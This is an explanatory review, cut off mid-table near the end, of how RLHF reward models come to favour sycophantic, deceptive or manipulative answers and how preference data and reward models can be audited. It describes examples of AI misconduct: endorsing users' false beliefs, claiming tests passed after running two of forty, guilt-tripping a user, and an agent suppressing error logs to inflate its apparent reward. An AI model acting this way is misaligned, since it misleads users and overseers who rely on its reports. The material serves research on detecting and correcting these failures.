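# Reward models that favour deceptive or manipulative answers, and how to audit them against ethical, legal and social norms

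## What a reward model is, and what it means for one to reward deception

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do this because nobody can write a formula that identifies a good answer to every question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many of these choices, train a reward model to predict them, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

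If a reward model scores a confident falsehood above a hesitant truth, or flattery above sound advice, training on those scores makes falsehood and flattery more common. This can happen without anyone wanting it, and the mathematics needed to see how is simple.

### From comparisons to a score

The people who compare answers are called raters. They are recruited for the job and are distinct from the users who later talk to the product. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) reports that this reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts and puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at roughly a dollar or more. Records of which of two or more answers somebody judged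 better are called preference data.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the gap is 1. The model then predicts that raters will prefer the first answer about 73% of the time, because 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

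Fitting uses the formula in reverse, working from raters' choices to scores. Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one number, the score. They then adjust the network so that it assigns a high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the network gave 73% to the answer the rater chose, the penalty is 0.31; had the rater chosen the other answer, it would be 1.31. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict the choices.

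Only the differences between a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt are meaningful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proved that adding to every score an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the language model that training would ideally produce. Someone checking a reward model therefore can't interpret a score of 4 for a flattering answer without knowing what a frank answer to the same prompt would have scored.

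The formula also does not distinguish disagreement among raters from inconsistency in each rater's choices. A one-point gap can mean that every rater picks the first answer 73% of the time, or that 73% of raters always pick it and 27% never do.

### From a score to a trained model

The language model in training is called the policy, and for present purposes it is a probability distribution: for each prompt, it gives every possible answer some chance of appearing. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

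average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under that policy and its probability under the starting model. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and because a policy trained without the penalty can end up producing only a few high-scoring phrases.

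The problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the sum of all those products for the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one again. The formula describes the target of training, which real algorithms only approximate.

From here on, β stands for optimisation pressure, or how strongly training pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, as in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). A larger β means more pressure. Lambert and Rafailov instead multiply the penalty by β, so in their notation a larger value means less pressure.

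Suppose a user has stated a mistaken belief. The starting model endorses it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and the reward model scores the endorsement 2 and the correction 1. The share of endorsements rises with the optimisation pressure β, to 40% at β = 1, 83% at β = 3 and 97% at β = 5. The one-point gap means that raters preferred the endorsement about three times in four, but under enough pressure the model endorses the mistake almost every time. If the starting model almost never endorses the mistake, endorsements will remain rare unless the pressure or the reward for them is very high.

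A developer can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model draws N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In the invented case, the endorsement scores highest whenever it is drawn, so the user sees it 59% of the time with four draws and 97% with sixteen. N therefore controls how strongly the reward model influences the output, as β does in training.

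Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log N − (N − 1)/N is an upper bound on how far this selection moves the answers from the starting model. For some years, many papers had treated the formula as exact. With two equally likely answers, for example, the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the selected answer beats a fresh draw from the starting model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 80% for four draws.

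### Other sources of reward in 2026

Some developers no longer use a separate network fitted to human comparisons as a source of reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave it up for its V4 series, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Simple rules or test cases supply the reward where a program can check the result. For everything else, the model in training also acts as the grader, scoring answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. At OpenAI, reward models trained on millions of human judgements shape what the company's models learn, as Sodhi, Li and colleagues wrote in March 2026 in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*.

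A developer can read a rubric to see what earns points, since the reward is typically the weighted share of criteria that the grader marks as met. The reward can still be wrong if the grader credits a criterion the answer does not meet or if the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and found that, even with a strong grader, answers became more complete while their factual correctness declined. A grader may also accept a claim as present when the answer only hints at it, so an answer can earn points for material it only seems to cover.

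Replacing raters with a language model has a similar effect. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward then inherits the judging model's blind spots. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. AI judges may therefore be more consistent than human raters, but training will still find and repeat their systematic errors.

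Automatic checkers are the hardest to influence through tone, because a warm tone will not make a failing program pass its tests. But most check only the final result. An invented derivation that ends in the correct number gets full marks, as Wang and colleagues note, even though it misleads readers who trust it.

The remaining method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express the reward of an answer as (1/β) times the logarithm of its new probability over its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt, so developers can train on the comparisons without computing it. The two sets of probabilities still imply a reward, which favours flattery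 if the raters did. An auditor can compute this reward only with access to both the starting model and the trained model.

### False, deceptive, manipulative and sycophantic answers

A model gives a false answer if it says ethanol boils at 87 °C, when the actual boiling point is 78 °C. It can make this error even if nothing about the reward encouraged it.

A deceptive answer tends to give its reader a false belief and earns reward for doing so. For example, a user asks a model whether a program is ready to use. The model replies that every test it ran passed, but doesn't mention that it ran only two of the forty tests. The reply is true, but it leads the user to believe that the program has been fully tested, and the reward model scores it above a reply that says most of the tests were not run.

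A manipulative answer influences a person's choice by exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement, whereas an honest answer would give reasons. For example, a user asks how to cancel a language course subscription, and the model replies that people who quit at this stage usually disappoint those who believed in them. The reply works through guilt, and it hardly matters whether the claim is true.

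A sycophantic answer endorses or flatters the user's stated view or wish at the expense of truth or sound advice. For example, a user says they plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant because restaurants rarely fail, and the model praises the plan as well thought out. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy more narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the prompt reveals, which makes it countable. Other definitions also include excessive praise and uncritical emotional support.

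These categories overlap. Praise for the restaurant plan is also deceptive if the reward model prefers it to a warning, since it leaves the user with a false belief about the risk. A rough way to tell deception from plain error is to correct the misleading part of an answer without changing its length or tone, then score both versions. If the correction lowers the score, the model is rewarding the false belief. Correcting a plain error, such as changing 87 to 78, should not lower the score.

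Deception ordinarily implies intent, and whether a language model can intend anything is disputed. Most writers on the subject avoid the question. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of early cases, counts a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also looks at effects, but adds that the false belief must lead to actions that benefit the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) starts from a stricter definition by Ward and colleagues, in which the deceiver intentionally causes the other party's decision. It then relaxes this condition for algorithms, so that an algorithm deceives if it causes someone to accept a falsehood and does not itself operate as though the falsehood were true. True statements and strategic omissions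 can qualify.

For a reward model, the workable definitions of deception are those based on its effect, because the model only scores text, and its scores either favour misleading text or do not. The drawback is that these definitions give the same label to a language model that has picked up a phrase raters like and to one that works out what its reader believes and plans around it, and those two would need quite different remedies.

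### How a reward comes to favour deception

A reward model can learn to favour deceptive answers without anyone intending it. A rater reads two answers, perhaps on a subject they don't know well, and picks the one that seems better. The record shows which answer won, but usually not why. Fitting the reward model then raises the scores of answers with whatever features predict winning. Accuracy should be one of these features, but a confident manner or agreement with what the user already thinks may be another, and these are often easier to detect in the text than accuracy. Training the language model against the reward model then multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor that grows with its score, regardless of which features raised that score.

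Sodhi and colleagues found traces of this at OpenAI, where a reward model fitted to the preferences of ordinary users had learned to favour mild sycophancy and confident, affirming language. They comment that human preferences do not automatically match human intent. Shapira and colleagues, who have measured a bias towards agreement in reward scores, add that optimisation amplifies such a bias only if the reward already contains it. When the reward is learned from preference data, they trace the bias to the feedback. If an automatic checker, which should track correctness directly, showed the same bias, they would call it a failure of specification.

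### What an audit is

An audit of a reward model is a systematic check of its scores, data or documentation against a stated standard. Someone who scores a thousand pairs of answers and reports that the model prefers longer ones has made a measurement, which becomes an audit only when there is a standard for judging whether that preference is acceptable.

The standards people name most often are fairness, accountability and transparency. Fairness means that a reward model's scores do not depend on things irrelevant to an answer's quality, such as its dialect or the group of people it mentions. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation is responsible for the reward and can be made to correct it. Transparency means that people outside the development team can find out what the model rewards and where its data came from.

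None of these requires honesty. A reward model could favour flattering answers equally for users of every background, have a named team responsible for it, and come with full documentation of the raters' instructions, and still teach a language model to tell people what they want to hear. An audit for deception or manipulation therefore needs a separate standard, covering what an answer leads its reader to believe and how it influences their actions.

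Researchers disagree about why reward models favour deceptive or manipulative answers. Some blame what raters like, and would fix this with better preference data. Others think that evaluators, human or machine, cannot see enough to tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. A more radical view is that approval is the wrong target, even when the people giving it are well informed. Researchers also disagree about whether to audit the reward model itself, by testing and interpreting its scores, or the developer's process and the resulting language model. Much of this disagreement depends on whether a clean audit of a reward model predicts how the model trained on it will behave, and on whose norms the audit should apply.

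## The view that the fault lies in what raters like

Most people like to hear that they are right. If raters do too, the reward model learned from their comparisons will favour agreement, and training will produce a language model more agreeable than any rater asked for. On this view, the reward model and the training algorithm work as designed and the fault lies in the raters' preferences, so developers should collect better preference data or correct for the bias in the data they have. Shapira and colleagues point out that this explanation fits OpenAI's own account of its over-agreeable GPT-4o update of 2025, in which the company blamed too much weight on short-term preference signals.

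### The evidence of 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the view its first substantial support. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all long since replaced. The assistants praised an argument more warmly when the user claimed to like it. They also abandoned correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

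Human feedback had shaped all five assistants, so the next step was to look at the feedback. Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public collection of human comparisons released by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. One feature was truthfulness, another was empathy, and two concerned whether the answer matched what the user believed. Each verdict became a number φ: +1 if the first answer had more of the feature, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were level. They then fitted a weight α for each feature:

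P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the gap in scores split into 23 named features. It predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the named features captured nearly everything the larger model had learned to predict.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the first. These raters also favoured truthful answers, so the difficulty arises when an answer can't both be truthful and match the user's beliefs.

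Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher in 45% of cases. The endorsements were unusually strong because the researchers had used a reward model to help pick each one from 4,096 drafts, and they had not selected the corrections this way. Everyday flattery would probably score higher than corrections less often.

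In a further test, a language model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the Claude 2 reward model selected the one it scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer endorsed the error about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% if a perfect judge of truth had chosen from the same answers. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model gave its highest score to an answer that endorsed the error even though a truthful one was available.

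The effect on ordinary answers was less consistent. Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts made some kinds of sycophancy rarer, including repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But repeating such mistakes became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, as did biased feedback. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. So by 2023 there was good evidence that raters' preferences contributed to sycophancy, but no account of when optimisation would increase or reduce it.

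### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues supplied that account in 2026. Take a prompt that reveals a false belief, and let A equal 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The average of A is then the share of answers that agree. Ideal RLHF training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × reward) and divides by Z, the average of those multipliers under the starting model. The new share of agreeing answers is therefore the average of A × e^(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the old share leaves

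change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is calculated over the starting model's answers and is positive when agreeing answers have larger multipliers than correcting ones. Z is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether agreement rises or falls.

Because A takes only two values, the formula simplifies. Write p for the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ for the average multiplier among them, and m₀ for the average multiplier among correcting answers:

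change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p(1 − p) approaches zero when the starting model almost always or almost never agrees with the user. If a model very probably gives the same answer whatever the user believes, its rate of agreement is therefore hard to change.

Under light pressure, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and m₁ − m₀ is close to β times the *agreement gap*, which is the average reward of answers that endorse the false belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it. A little training will increase agreement if the gap is positive and reduce it if the gap is negative. Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, but uses an answer's rank among the starting model's answers instead of its reward. As N grows, the few highest-ranked answers have more influence.

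The agreement gap comes from how raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the probability q that raters prefer the agreeing answer and convert it to log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), which is the difference in scores at which the Bradley–Terry formula predicts q. They then average these log-odds over all pairs. If raters' choices fit the formula exactly and data are unlimited, this average equals the gap.

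Real choices fit only roughly, so a positive average guarantees a positive gap only if it is large compared with the misfit. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the average is +0.32 but the fitted reward model has a gap of −0.07.

### A worked example

Say that raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, whichever agreeing and correcting answers they compare. The log-odds are log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1, so every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer. If the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time, the new share at β = 1 is

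0.3 × e / (0.3 × e + 0.7) = 0.82 / 1.52 = 54%

At β = 3 the multiplier is e³, about 20, and the share reaches 90%.

This calculation assumes that all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers get another. Without that assumption, raters' choices are a less reliable guide to how the trained model will behave. Imagine that nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is crude flattery, which they prefer only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the tactful answers and −4.60 for the crude ones, and the weighted average is −0.09. Log-odds have no lower limit, so a few near-certain rejections can cancel many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreement wins almost every comparison.

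Even when the gap is negative, training makes tactful flattery more common while removing crude flattery.

| | Every agreeing answer wins 73% of comparisons | Nine in ten win 60%, one in ten wins 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement gap | about +1 | −0.09 |
| Agreement before training | 30% | 30% |
| Agreement at β = 1 | 54% | 37% |
| Agreement at β = 3 | 90% | 57% |

In the second case, agreement falls only if β is below about 0.1. Counting raters' choices would correctly predict more agreement here, whereas calculating the average reward would wrongly predict less. In other cases the count would be misleading instead. It is safer to calculate m₁ and m₀ at the pressure the developer intends to use.

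### Cancelling the incentive

If agreement earns too much reward, a developer can subtract some. Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest correction that works. Among all policies that endorse the false belief no more often than the starting model did, they look for the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

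penalty = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the first case above, m₁ / m₀ equals e^β, so the penalty is 1 at any pressure. Answers that agree then score the same as answers that correct, and agreement returns to 30%. In the second case, the penalty depends on the pressure. It is 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.37 at β = 3.

The penalty lowers the score of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it reduces how often the model agrees but preserves the advantage of tactful answers over crude ones. After training, 30% of answers still endorse the mistake, and almost all of them are now the kind that raters find appealing.

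Shapira and colleagues derive this correction but do not test it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a cruder measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that reveal a false belief.

Either version needs a reliable detector of agreement. Implicit agreement is hard to tell from neutrality, because people often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and an answer can endorse a belief by leaving things out. Once the detector's output affects the reward, training will also teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer must also know which users are wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. A developer who could reliably identify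 false beliefs might do better to reward true answers directly.

### How often rewards favour agreement

To see how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from public tests and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the model's earlier answer. A language model answered each prompt 64 times when told to support the user and 64 times when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

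The agreement gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Challenges such as "Are you sure?" produced slightly more positive gaps than suggestions did, and the largest reward model was no better than the smallest. The researchers then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N sampling with a different language model. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and rarer on those with a negative gap. That language model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before.

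The success of the prediction is firmer than the 30–40% figure. The gap came from answers written under instructions, yet it predicted what happened to answers that another model wrote without those instructions. The 30–40% figure is less certain because instructions to support the user change an answer's tone as well as its content. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. Some prompts also contained no real mistake. One of three that they drew at random asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

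Even at face value, the figure means that correcting the user's error scored higher than agreeing with it on most prompts, so the human choices behind these reward models did not favour agreement with error across the board. The view can still hold, because scoring agreement higher on a third of prompts is enough to make a model unreliable when its users are mistaken.

### Auditing preference data

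If the comparisons are at fault, a developer can look for the problem before training a model. One way is to name the suspect features in advance, as Sharma and colleagues did. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) applied this method to all 160,800 pairs in hh-rlhf and to a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, before and after training on those pairs. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer for 19 features. The data were meant to teach two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which the researchers call spoiler features, included eloquence and a positive tone.

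A regression of the scores on these labels shows how many points each feature adds to the score when the others are held fixed. After training, the figure for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09, and the figure for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training moved the reward towards what its designers wanted, but an eloquent answer still scored higher than a plain one whose other labels were the same.

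After training, the reward model still scored the answer the human had rejected above the chosen one in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human's choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the human both before and after training, but in only 34% of those where it had disagreed both times. Perhaps the raters made mistakes that both models detected, or perhaps the two models share a bias. Revel and colleagues attribute much of the problem to unclear data, because GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs.

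They also had a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs, changing the style but keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices dropped from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tracked, only changes in how positive an answer sounded had a statistically significant effect, raising the odds of a new mismatch by 12–13%. The effect is modest, but a reward model that is sensitive to tone could favour flattering answers.

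An auditor who names features in advance finds only what they thought to look for. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, avoid this by having a language model compress a set of comparisons into a short list of written principles that would explain them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, learns to rebuild each difference from about four of 32 features. A language model describes each feature in words, and another checks the description against new pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

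The features are informative even without the raters' choices. If both answers in every pair flatter the user, raters cannot express a dislike of flattery. Movva and colleagues therefore separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters expressed.

In a study of seven datasets, raters' preferences differed sharply. In hh-rlhf, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points, but raters in PRISM, a collection of conversations on contentious topics, marked down definitive opinions by 8. In a dataset called Community Alignment, optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 points, while a critical stance helped on Reddit. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, answers claiming that the model could generate images did only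 3 points worse than answers admitting that it could not.

Raters do not all like the same things, so a developer who chooses a dataset is also choosing a set of tastes. Many developers mix several datasets, and the raters' tastes may contradict each other.

Raters' choices can also show a pattern that does not reflect their tastes. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A reward model fitted to these choices could still learn to mark sustainability down everywhere, including where it matters. The reward would then be wrong even though the raters had judged well, so the raters cannot take all the blame.

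The best evidence that preference data control the reward comes from an experiment on refusals. LMArena users voted heavily against answers that refused a request, by 31 points, and often chose toxic content instead. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on these votes, and it picked the safe answer in a standard test only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. The score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Only the labels had changed, so they caused the improvement. A similar experiment on flattery would be the natural test of the view, but the audits described here do not include one.

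These methods can't reliably show whether raters reward false answers, which limits their use for studying deception. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their method can show that raters like confidence, but not that they chose a confident false answer over a hesitant true one. The audits with named features include labels for truth or agreement, but those labels are a language model's judgements.

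Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy does not examine how people perceive the answers. Community Alignment partly addresses this, because some of its raters explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues found that 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature their method had identified in the pair, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the rest. This is encouraging, since the method never saw the explanations, but it leaves many choices unexplained.

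### What the starting model contributes

Developers build a reward model from a language model that already has leanings of its own. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that raters therefore can't fully explain what a reward model favours. They had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, which psychologists call "agency". Those built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about love and relationships, or "communion". In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest.

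To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The difference between the two was widest at the start, then narrowed and levelled off about a third of the way through a run on some 77,000 comparisons. In runs of different sizes, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from both after that many. A pair of reward models from another group kept a striking difference after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their design deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

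This is a real limit on the view. Two developers could buy the same comparisons from the same raters and end up with different rewards, so clean data do not guarantee a clean reward model. But the experiments concern one-word answers about what is good or bad, which raters seldom compare. The starting model's leanings may well survive mainly where the comparisons offer little guidance. Where the comparisons cover a question directly, as with LMArena's refusals, changing a thousand labels made a large difference to a reward model of similar size. Christian and colleagues also did not test whether reward models inherit a preference for agreeing with users.

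*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 publicly available models from five families, at different stages of training. It found two kinds with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models trained only to predict text but present in every model that had gone through later training. Most of the models with later training abandoned confident answers as often as uncertain ones when the user objected and suggested an alternative.

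That result shows that pretraining causes little of this particular habit. The raters' preferences aren't necessarily the cause, though, because later training also includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers before any reward model is involved. Sharma and colleagues also saw sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning started.

### Why raters would prefer agreement

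Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters prefer answers that agree with the user. A rater may find a supportive answer kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and prefer the answer that matches it. If the second explanation accounts for much of the bias, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also compares the answers, and a developer could easily reduce it by having someone else compare them. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

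In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers pairs of answers to the misconceptions described earlier. One answer persuasively endorsed the misconception, and the other corrected it with an explanation. The workers had not written the prompts and could not check facts on the internet or by other means. Five people judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

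Some of these workers may have shared the misconception, and others may have had no opinion until a well-written answer persuaded them, but none were defending a belief they had just typed in. Either way, asking them to value honesty more would not have helped much, because they could not tell which answer was honest.

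## The view that evaluators cannot see enough to judge

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators had little information to judge from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that they saw video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds on average to compare them. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

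These evaluators wanted a real grasp but rewarded what looked like one from the camera's angle. Sharma's crowd-workers were in a similar position when they had to judge well-written misconceptions without being able to look anything up. Even a rater who cares only about the truth will reward an answer that looks right if checking it is too hard. A reward model fitted to such choices learns how answers look to someone with limited information, and training then produces answers that look good to that person. On this view, developers should help evaluators see more rather than try to change their preferences, which would achieve little.

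### How hiding an error can earn reward

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) formalises this idea. In its model, the evaluator has the right values but sees only partial evidence of what the AI system did, such as a log file. The evaluator estimates how likely each possible explanation is and judges by their average value, weighted by likelihood. Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if they were based on the full facts, so it trains the policy to maximise *apparent reward*, the value the evaluator believes they are getting.

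Suppose an AI agent has to install a piece of software, and the installation works half the time. The agent can run it normally, so that any error appears in the log, run it with a command that suppresses error messages, or skip it. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one, because the user keeps working with a broken system. Lang and colleagues use a similar case, but the numbers here are invented.

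| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | a success message | +4 | +4 |
| It failed and the error is visible | an error message | −2 | −2 |
| It failed and the error is hidden | nothing | −6 | −1.2 |
| The agent never tried | nothing | 0 | −1.2 |

On seeing an empty log, the evaluator believes there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent never tried, which gives the figure of −1.2 (0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0). An empty log therefore scores better than an error message.

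An agent that leaves errors visible has a true average value of (4 − 2) / 2 = +1, which is also what the evaluator sees. An agent that hides errors has a true average of (4 − 6) / 2 = −1, but the evaluator sees (4 − 1.2) / 2 = +1.4. Training on this feedback therefore favours hiding errors, although the evaluator would be appalled to learn what the agent was doing. Hiding errors loses its advantage only if the evaluator suspects a hidden failure behind at least a third of empty logs.

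Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. They measure how much an evaluator overestimates a policy's reward on average, counting only the cases where the estimate is too high. A policy shows deceptive inflation if both this average overestimate and its apparent reward are higher than a reference policy's. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 2.4 and the apparent reward from 1 to 1.4.

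An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose a program installs silently when all goes well. A silent success is worth 4, and a success with a long, tedious log is worth 3. If the evaluator thinks silence is as likely to mean that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, as that it succeeded, a silent success appears to be worth only 2. The agent then gets a higher reward for producing the log. This is called *overjustification*, where the policy reduces how much the evaluator underestimates it but achieves less true value.

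The two definitions cover every case in which limited sight leads training astray, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. The reason is a simple identity:

apparent reward = true reward + average overestimate − average underestimate

Training can prefer a policy with a higher apparent reward but a lower true reward than the best policy. Lang and colleagues prove that when this happens, evaluators must overestimate the preferred policy's reward more than the best policy's (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both. They extend the result to direct preference optimisation, so doing without a separate reward model does not prevent the problem.

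The argument depends on evaluators having wrong beliefs about the policy. An evaluator who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors, and reasoned perfectly, would on average give the right score even without seeing the log. Lang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic. The policy changes during training, so an evaluator who rightly trusted an empty log at the start may be wrong to trust it later.

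Wang and colleagues describe the same weakness more generally. An evaluator gives the same score to behaviours it cannot tell apart, so during training the model drifts towards whichever is easiest to produce.

### What evaluators accepted under time pressure

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model with human feedback makes real people worse at judging its answers. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge the program, and could run it and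 write their own tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They earned more for correct judgements, so they had a financial incentive to judge accurately.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a general reward model fitted to votes from a public chatbot site, and another against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to mimic evaluators in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training.

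| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
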